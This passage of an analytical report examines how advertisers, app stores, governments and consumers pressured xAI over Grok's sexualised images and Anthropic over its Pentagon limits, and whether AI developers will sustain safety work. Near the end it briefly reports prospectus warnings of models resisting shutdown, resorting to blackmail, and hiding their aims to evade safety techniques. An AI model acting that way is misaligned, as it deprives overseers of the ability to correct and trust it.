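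Enforcing safety rules can also mean turning away paying customers. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The violations included reselling access without permission and using Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, such as Russia, according to the Russian trade site Sostav (2026). Much of this income may therefore have been unrelated to dangerous use. Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, and blocked large numbers of Russian accounts in October.

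## Grok's sexualised images and the response to them

In late December 2025, X users began making sexualised images of real people with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which then owned X. xAI restricted the feature twice within 16 days. Advertisers, app stores and governments all had some leverage over the company, so the episode is a test of which of them can change the behaviour of an AI developer. The evidence is clearest for Apple, which rejected an update to the Grok app until xAI made further changes. X's advertising revenue fell sharply in the same months, but it is unclear whether any advertisers left because of the images.

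### What Grok produced

Grok has an account on X where it takes requests from users and posts the results publicly. On 29 December X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in photographs or show them in sexual poses.

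Musk at first joined in, reposting generated pictures of himself, Bill Gates and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. He later said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. That claim covers only naked images, and many of the images showed people in underwear or swimwear.

ChatGPT's conversations are private, which makes a scandal there hard to discover. Grok's images were public posts, so researchers could count them.

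### The estimate of 3 million

The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Using AI software to help, the researchers classified 12,995 of these, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million, or 190 a minute. The researchers also estimated that 23,000 images appeared to show children.

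The sample is large enough that, if the researchers classified every image correctly, sampling error would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain, because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and age is often hard to judge from an altered picture.

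Classification is a bigger source of doubt than sampling. Researchers have to decide what counts as sexualised, and software can misapply their definition. Researchers also can't tell from an image whether the person in it consented, so 3 million is an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims or of non-consensual images.

The New York Times separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. This is closer to the non-profit's estimate than it appears in Heise's *Analyses*, which presents the two as a range from 1.8 million to 3 million. The newspaper's figure covers only women over nine days, while the non-profit's 3 million covers 11 days and includes men and children. Newswav puts the non-profit's figure for women alone at almost 2 million.

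Both counts came out on 22 January, eight days after xAI's second restriction. They are good evidence of the scale of the abuse, but they can't have prompted the company's first responses.

### The order of events

| Date | Outside pressure | What xAI or X did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | | Launched the editing feature |
| 9 January 2026 | Public outcry under way | Limited the feature to paying users |
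| 14 January | Outcry continuing | Added technical barriers to undressing people |
| By 15 January | Calls for Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores | |
| January | Apple rejected a Grok update and threatened to remove the app | Changed the app until Apple accepted it |
| By 22 January | Several countries had banned Grok | |
| February | Ireland's data protection regulator opened an investigation | |
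| 20 April | French prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning | Musk didn't attend |
| By 20 May | Lawsuits over the images | SpaceX set money aside for litigation |

The restriction of 9 January was weak. It limited the feature to paying subscribers, so fewer people could use it, and paying users may be easier to trace. But it also meant X could earn money from the same requests that had caused the outcry. The change five days later targeted the abuse itself.

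Public anger came before both changes. It is harder to say which institution mattered most, because they all reacted within the same few weeks. A news report carried by LexisNexis says the images prompted several countries to ban Grok and outraged regulators. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) lists investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California, among other places.

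The form of the restrictions also suggests that xAI was worried about the law. xAI said in January that it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people, and that it stopped users generating such images in places where they were illegal. Following legal borders makes sense if a company fears prosecutors and national bans, but would do little to reassure advertisers, since a screenshot embarrasses a brand wherever the image was made. As Reuters describes it, though, the first measure had no geographical limit, so fear of the law probably wasn't the only motive.

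Blocking a type of request is also cheap. xAI didn't have to rebuild the safety teams that Musk had cut after buying Twitter, and it gave up only whatever subscriptions and attention the feature brought in. It may have responded quickly because it had so little to lose, rather than because the pressure was unusually strong.

### Apple's private threat

Apple's part became public only in April, when NBC News obtained a letter Apple had sent to three American senators. According to the letter, quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Apple reviewed new versions of X and Grok and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app unless the developer made more changes. Apple accepted the second submission, according to The Next Web's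 *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (2026).

Apple demanded more changes, xAI made them, and Apple let the app stay. This sequence comes closer than anything else in the episode to showing cause and effect. Its main weakness as evidence is that the account comes from Apple, which had reason to show the senators that it had acted.

Apple's finding also matches Engadget's report on 22 January that the separate Grok app was still undressing real people, although X had restricted the feature on 14 January. That suggests Apple rejected the update after the second restriction. If so, Apple's threat explains the later changes to the app but not the first changes on X.

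An app store can put pressure on a developer in ways that advertisers can't. Apple can act without persuading other companies to join it. It can examine the product, tell the developer what is wrong and check the next version. If an advertiser leaves, someone else may buy the space, but a developer whose app is removed from the App Store has no comparable way to reach iPhone users. Apple also made its threat privately, so Musk could comply without publicly giving in. That may have been easier for him than meeting the demands of the advertisers he had insulted in 2023.

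Lawmakers had demanded that Apple and Alphabet, Google's owner, remove X and Grok, so they may deserve some of the credit for Apple's threat. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites an investigation, published on 28 January, which found that Apple and Google hosted dozens of apps for making fake nude images. Those apps were much less famous than Grok. If Apple enforces its rules most firmly when an app is in the news, its pressure on developers may fade as the coverage does, as advertisers' pressure did.

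### Whether advertisers left

X's advertising revenue was $710 million in the first half of 2026, down from $870 million a year earlier. Bell (2026), in *We just got our first real look*, gives quarterly figures, from which the missing one for early 2025 follows by subtraction:

| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $444m | $343m | −23% |
| Second quarter | $426m | $367m | −14% |
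| First half | $870m | $710m | −18% |

The largest fall came in the quarter that included the worst of the scandal, but SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, attributed it to X's move to a new advertising platform. It stated in its quarterly filing that the move "impacted ad sales for a short period of time". Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) quotes the filing but questions this explanation, because SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, credited the same platform with the slight rise from the first quarter to the second.

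Johnsen's two explanations are compatible, because moving to a new system can disrupt sales for a few weeks and improve them later. Revenue was still 14% lower in the second quarter than a year before, which is a bigger problem. If the disruption had ended by April, and X would have been 14% down in the first quarter anyway, the disruption would account for about $40 million of the $160 million first-quarter fall, leaving $120 million to explain. This split is rough, and the disruption may have lasted longer than SpaceX's wording implies.

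MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026) points to older grievances, including X's retreat from brand safety and its lawsuits against advertisers. These help explain why X earns so much less than Twitter did, but they are less convincing as reasons for a sudden drop in 2026, because they were already present in 2025, when X's advertising revenue grew by about 6%. The cause of the reversal probably began around the turn of the year, which fits the timing of both the images and the new advertising platform.

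X also said in January that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned, according to Bell. That figure counts advertisers rather than spending, so it includes any brand that came back with a tenth of its old budget. It also concerns recovery from earlier withdrawals, so it provides little information about how brands reacted to the images.

The revenue figures are therefore consistent with some advertisers leaving over the images, but they don't show who spent less or why. They also don't rule out the simpler possibility that xAI restricted Grok because it expected advertisers to leave. Its sales staff would have heard complaints long before the quarterly figures were available.

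Advertisers had more leverage over xAI in January than they did later in the year. CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that revenue at SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, rose more than ninefold to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it must have been below $850 million a year earlier. X's advertising revenue averaged about $485 million a quarter in the second half of 2025, so advertising probably made up more than half of the business's revenue just before the scandal.

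If X's advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was close to the second quarter's $367 million, it was only about 5% of the AI business's revenue and 2.5% of SpaceX's. Most of the AI business's revenue now comes from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Those customers are paying for data centres, and the images Grok generates don't affect how well the data centres work.

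### Whether the restrictions held

Journalists kept finding failures after January. In February, Reuters reported that Grok generated sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects hadn't consented. In mid-April, NBC News found that Grok was still publicly generating such images, including some of actors and pop stars. Reuters concluded that the restrictions appeared to have slowed the abuse but not stopped it.

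The February result is the more troubling of the two because Grok had the information it needed to refuse. A filter can miss an unfamiliar face or unusual wording, but an explicit statement that someone hasn't consented is an easy case. The April result matters because NBC found the images in public, where X could most easily have detected them, three months after X promised to block them.

These tests show that the restrictions had gaps, but not how large the gaps were. A journalist's test measures whether someone trying to produce a bad image can succeed, and Grok could fail such a test while producing 99% fewer of these images than before. The January estimate measured what Grok generated across X, but its 11 days ended at about the time of the first restriction, so it can't show how well the restrictions worked. Repeating the same random sampling in April would have given a much better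 answer.

The tests also do not show how long xAI's response will last, because several investigations were still open when NBC ran its test. The gaps in April suggest that the restrictions were incomplete while xAI was still under scrutiny.

### What SpaceX told investors

When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to disclose its legal and commercial risks in a prospectus. The prospectus acknowledged allegations that people had used the company's AI products to create explicit images without consent and content that sexualised children. According to Reuters, it warned that the investigations could lead to lawsuits and government action, and that the company could lose some markets, as it had before.

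According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, the prospectus also covered Grok's permissive settings, including a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations, which the company described as potentially "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings". Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* reports that SpaceX warned that these settings could cause regulatory and reputational harm, including through exploitative images made without consent. SpaceX still offered both modes when it published the warning, so the prospect of reputational harm was evidently not enough to make it withdraw them.

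American securities law requires companies to list what might go wrong, and a thorough list helps protect them if investors later sue, so a risk disclosure isn't a forecast. SpaceX also says in its third-quarter report that discussing a risk doesn't mean it has occurred. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a version of the prospectus, warns about the company's plans for Mars in much the same tone.

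The statement that the company had already lost access to some markets carries more weight than the general warnings because it is a claim about the past. So does the amount set aside for lawsuits. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images. That is over three times the fall in X's advertising revenue in the first half of 2026, and nobody has shown that the images caused even part of that fall. But the $500 million also covers unrelated cases, so the two amounts can't be used to compare legal and advertising pressure directly.

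### Why market access matters more to SpaceX

A company banned from a country can't earn money from anyone there, including users who don't mind the offending content. Brazil blocked X in 2024 after the company refused to comply with a judge's order. X later complied, and Brazil lifted the ban. Musk had tolerated losing about half of Twitter's advertising revenue without restoring its safety staff, so X's compliance in Brazil suggests that he finds a national ban harder to ignore.

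In the same dispute, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX, in August 2024 over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX didn't own at the time. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that other governments might take similar action. Starlink had 13.6 million subscribers by the third quarter of 2026 and has been SpaceX's main source of money. SpaceX's merger with xAI therefore made X's advertisers less important to the parent company, but it also gave governments that object to Grok a more valuable business to threaten.

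Reuters found it unclear whether a government could shut out all of SpaceX over Grok or only xAI. Governments may also hesitate to cut off an internet service that their own citizens use. Musk also doesn't always comply with legal demands. In April, he ignored a French summons over allegations that included complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material.

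## The 2026 Pentagon dispute and the campaign to leave ChatGPT

Governments are also customers of AI developers. In February 2026 the Trump administration stopped buying from Anthropic because the company wouldn't lift two limits on the military's use of Claude. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and many consumers deleted ChatGPT or signed up for Claude. Keeping the limits therefore lost Anthropic one customer but helped it win others. Its revenue has grown very quickly since, although a court blocked the most damaging part of the government's punishment within a month.

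### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but wouldn't let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, which can attack without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on being free to put any technology it acquired to any lawful use, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

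Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, and it worried about the effect of AI surveillance on civil life. The Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't dictate how the military operates, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Both positions are reasonable. Unlike a software supplier, an elected government answers to voters and courts for its wars. But a supplier can normally decide what it sells, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

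On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation required all military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. That put far more revenue at risk than the Pentagon contract was worth, because many large American companies do some work for the military.

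### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a risk, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. The company challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the designation on 26 March | Appeals court refused in April to pause it |
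| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. In an internal memo, the Pentagon had given the company's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. The government also argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to Claude after installing it in a military system, but Lin found that the company had no such access.

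The government's conduct undermined its case too. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Officials also kept discussing possible work with Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin thought both were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

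The appeals court in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but it didn't think Anthropic's motives mattered under the second law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a redesign that stopped Claude from doing things the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

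Seventeen former national security officials have urged the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the Pentagon decided first and found reasons later, because Hegseth signed the formal determination four days after announcing the designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

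For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Washington ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions in lost business. The appeals court refused to pause the designation in April, describing the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It also warned that customers might delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra contractual protections, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

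The lost contract itself was small for Anthropic. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in the first nine months of 2026, that would have been about 0.6% of the company's revenue.

Any wider damage is hard to find in the accounts. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the designation. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. Some defence contractors may still have dropped Claude or decided against it, and revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

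These results also can't show how Anthropic would have fared if Hegseth's original order had stayed in effect. Lin blocked it after four weeks, before most large companies could have replaced a supplier.

### The campaign against ChatGPT

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified networks. Earlier that week, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026). The agreement reportedly contained similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). If so, users may have been angrier about OpenAI taking Anthropic's place than about the terms.

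A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to leave ChatGPT. Activists started it after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political group supporting Trump. Early on, the organisers counted more than 17,000 people who had cancelled their subscriptions or pledged to do so, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

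After the Pentagon agreement, the campaign's total reached 1.2 million and then 2.5 million, but it no longer counted only cancellations and pledges to cancel. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*, an online forum post, had noticed that the campaign's website let visitors tick several boxes, only one of which was for cancelling a subscription, and seemed to count anyone who ticked any of them. psstpsst later wrote in *Raving Against the Machine* that more than four million people had cancelled, which is probably far too high given how the campaign counted its supporters.

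Even if all 2.5 million people had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, only 1.5% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. The real loss was probably much smaller, since most ChatGPT users don't pay.

### How many people deleted the app

The best evidence of what users did comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates mobile app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, by the firm's analyst Lee (2026), gives estimates for the first few days, and Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the following weeks. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) relays the firm's monthly comparisons.

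| Period in 2026 | Change in ChatGPT uninstalls | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February (US) | +295% | The day before |
| 28 February to 3 March, daily average (US) | +200% | The previous 30 days |
| 9 to 15 March, the peak week (US) | About +200% | The app's average |
| March | +413% | March 2025 |
| April | +132% | April 2025 |

People deleted the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate for at least part of the first half of March. Comparisons with 2025 probably exaggerate the reaction, because ChatGPT had gained many users since then, so more people could delete it. By June, uninstalls had fallen closer to their average, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026).

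Lee gives uninstalls as percentages rather than numbers of people, so the figures don't show how many customers ChatGPT lost. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and someone who deletes it can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

New downloads fell less than some headlines implied. ChatGPT's American downloads fell by 13% on Saturday 28 February, but they had risen by 14% on Friday, so Saturday's were only about 1% below Thursday's. They fell another 5% on Sunday, to about 6% below Thursday's. The app's daily American users also fell by 13% on Saturday, but much of that was probably the normal weekend decline, because Lee puts the fall from the previous week at only 2%.

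### How much Claude gained

Claude's US downloads roughly doubled over that Friday and Saturday, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude could grow quickly by attracting a small share of ChatGPT's users.

Claude was already rising before the dispute came to a head. It ranked 124th in Apple's App Store on 28 January, according to Lee, and 42nd just before its Super Bowl advertisements, according to Fortune (2026). By 22 February it seems to have been in the twenties. The dispute probably still made a large difference, because the last 20 or so places are much harder to climb than the first hundred.

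TechCrunch's *Claude subscriptions are rising* reports that Claude gained new paying users in record numbers between January and February, based on Indagari's analysis of anonymised card payments by about 28 million American consumers. The rise was steepest between late January, when the press began reporting the dispute, and 26 February, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to back down. OpenAI hadn't yet signed its agreement, so anger about it can't explain that part of the growth. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may have contributed, as may its Super Bowl advertisements and the new tools for programmers and office workers that it had released in January.

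Growth continued after a further spike in March. By mid-May, Claude had about 75% more paying consumers than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The gain lasted at least ten weeks after the agreement, longer than the worst period of uninstalls. It's unclear how many people who came because of the dispute stayed, since Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT kept new users better than Claude did.

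ChatGPT kept growing as well. OpenAI was still adding paid subscribers rapidly in March, according to Indagari's data, and ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May. But its share of the AI assistant market fell below 50% for the first time in March and was 46.4% in May, when Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%. Sensor Tower attributes Gemini's growth largely to Google's control of Android and other widely used products, so the dispute can't explain all of ChatGPT's lost share.

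### What OpenAI changed

Within days of the agreement, Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said the company would amend the contract so that the Pentagon couldn't use its systems for domestic surveillance of American citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He also called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision".

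The timing suggests that the public backlash deserves some credit for the amendment. OpenAI had just signed the contract, and it's hard to see why it would have reopened it so soon if nobody had objected. QuitGPT's contribution is harder to establish. It was already campaigning in February, and OpenAI hadn't responded publicly when TechRadar covered it. Many people who deleted the app may never have heard of the campaign. Altman had also endorsed a ban on mass surveillance before the boycott grew, so the amendment brought the contract closer to a position he had already taken.

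The amendment let OpenAI answer its critics and keep the Pentagon as a customer. It didn't end the uninstalls, which peaked a week or more after Altman's announcement.

### Why the two groups of customers disagreed

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's restrictions because they limited what it could do. Consumers lost nothing, since almost none of those with a $20 subscription want to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The only inconvenience of supporting the restrictions was changing apps. A safety measure that made Claude slower or more likely to refuse ordinary requests might have been less popular.

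The reward may have been worth more to Anthropic than the contract. Its subscriptions, including those sold to businesses, brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the dispute produced even 3% of that, it brought in more than the $200 million the Pentagon might have spent. Nobody has measured the share. Anthropic couldn't have counted on a reward of this size when Amodei refused on 26 February, because Claude's largest jump in downloads came afterwards. The company more likely acted on its convictions or to keep the trust of its staff and existing customers.

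The Pentagon also had a power that ordinary customers lack. An advertiser that left Facebook in 2020 could withdraw only its own money, whereas Hegseth tried to make thousands of other companies leave Anthropic too. Lin's ruling limited that threat more than consumers could have. A developer with less money for lawyers, or fewer customers outside the defence industry, might have given in.

### How far the dispute bears on model safety

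Anthropic's restrictions cost it mainly lost sales and legal fees. Refusing a type of customer use doesn't require more safety researchers or testing, so the consumer reaction is little evidence that people would reward a developer for spending money on those. The two forbidden uses are also easy to picture, whereas most subscribers would never find out if a developer halved the time it spent testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

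The Washington ruling relates more directly to model safety, because the majority based its decision partly on the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, and developers use the same kind of training to make models refuse dangerous requests. The former officials warned that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. The risk of designation is a weak reason for Anthropic to train a more compliant model, since it earned so little from the Pentagon, but a developer that depended on defence contracts would have a much stronger reason to do so.

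## Whether AI developers resemble social platforms

Anthropic's refusal won it customers, but most safety work is far less visible than a public dispute with the Pentagon. Social platforms cut much of their less visible safety work after 2022. AI developers differ from platforms in ways that should protect some of their safety work, but probably not research on the most severe risks.

### The argument from precedent

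The case for expecting AI developers to follow the platforms has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Social platforms paid for much of their safety work because a scandal might drive away advertisers or damage their standing with the public.
2. They cut much of that work when the pressure eased, or when an owner or a change of government gave them other priorities.
3. AI developers also do much of their safety work to protect their reputations.
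4. Nothing else, such as customers' needs, the law or the founders' convictions, would keep that work going if reputation stopped mattering.
5. AI developers will therefore cut much of their safety work when the pressure eases.

The platforms' record supports the first two premises only with qualifications. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) agree that scandals forced platforms to take safety more seriously. But they point out that X still removes child exploitation and harassment, and that Meta still publishes about 80 pages of rules for users. Both authors sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions.

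Platforms also had reasons to cut back that had little to do with advertisers. Ravi Iyer, who used to measure harmful content at Meta, said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that moderation had few defenders because it often didn't work and platforms sometimes silenced people by mistake (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025). He thought even trust and safety workers mostly wouldn't say the answer was to hire more of them.

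AI developers may face less of this opposition. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, argues that platforms spent 15 years fighting over whether each post should stay up. A chatbot writes its answers on request, so refusing a user doesn't remove anything they published. Some customers will still resent refusals, as the Pentagon did.

The third and fourth premises, about what motivates AI developers, are easier to dispute.

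### Safety as part of the product

AI developers can't separate safety from their product as easily as social platforms, which can dismiss half their moderators without changing how the site works. This is because the training that discourages dangerous answers also teaches a model to follow instructions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on people's ratings of its answers. People preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times its size that hadn't been trained this way.

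Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, developers would do this part of safety work even if they had no reputation to protect.

A trained model also keeps its behaviour if the developer lays off the people who trained it, but only until a new model replaces it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and it was the third version of Fable that year. Each version needs its own training and tests, so an AI developer has to decide several times a year whether to pay for safety again, whereas a platform's rule stays in force until somebody repeals it.

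Customer demand also overlaps only partly with safety. Iyer described a friend who asked a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas and was praised for asking a great question. Companies want people to use their products more, and flattery encourages them to. Iyer called the belief that more use is always more valuable the "original sin" of social media, and warned that AI companies with advertising would make the same mistake.

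An obedient model does what the business paying for it wants, so its obedience protects other people only if the business means well. So far, large customers have mostly used their leverage to ask for privacy, reliability and lower prices.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company warns in its prospectus that models could improve too fast for its safety measures to keep up, which could damage its reputation and business. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the brand and says failures could damage businesses' trust. Customers who chose Anthropic for its caution would have less reason to stay after a scandal, so it has more to lose than Facebook did.

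However, The State of AI, a news site, argues that for five years warnings about extinction did Anthropic very little harm and helped set it apart from its rivals. A prospectus is a stricter test of a company's warnings, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read Anthropic's prospectus closely and thought it downplayed both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats problems of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) as mostly routine. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

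The word "briefly" is debatable, since 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks of all kinds. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes passages about models that resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. Mowshowitz's point about costs is stronger, because a long list of dangers doesn't show what a company would give up to prevent them. The difference in tone could be because customers may like to hear that a supplier would delay a model for safety, while investors may see the same promise as a threat to their returns.

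The prospectus also warns that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. Sharing a reputation weakens each developer's incentive to protect it. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing such an accident. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If one developer halves its own risk, that figure drops only to 8.7%. The developer bears the whole cost of the improvement but removes only about a tenth of the danger to its business. The real incentive is probably stronger than this, because a company's own accident would hurt it more than a rival's.

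Rules that bound all five would be worth much more to each of them. This may help explain why Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. He also says Anthropic has shown "that it’s possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", as Observer reports. The two statements are compatible if care is profitable only up to a point.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's legal structure may shield its safety work from investors. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that ordinary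 shareholders can only trust the founders to do the right thing.

This arrangement protects safety work only while the founders want to protect it. Musk had firm control of X and used it to keep cutting safety work. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for safety, and reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

### The cost of going slower

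Platforms saved wages when they cut safety staff. For an AI developer, delay may be more expensive than wages. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to figures in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Suppose another month of safety tests had cost the company a third of that increase, or $1.8 billion. That would have been enough to pay 1,800 researchers $1 million each, and Anthropic has only about 5,300 employees. The one-third loss and the $1 million pay are invented, but the example shows why a company might keep its safety researchers and still refuse to wait for their results.

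Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. But Mowshowitz reports that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, resigned in September. According to The State of AI, Coxon said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quotes Coxon's warning that the leading developers are "gambling with our lives". This is one person's view after less than a year at the company.

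### Harms that may give no warning

YouTube had advertising scandals in 2017 and 2019, and each gave advertisers a new reason to complain. Many AI failures will probably follow the same pattern, as Grok's images did. The developer can see what went wrong, fix some of it and expect trouble if it happens again.

The worst failures may come without smaller ones first. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may not discover some of a model's abilities until after release. According to Nolan, the company also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". A developer needs to measure the danger to know whether its safety work reduces it.

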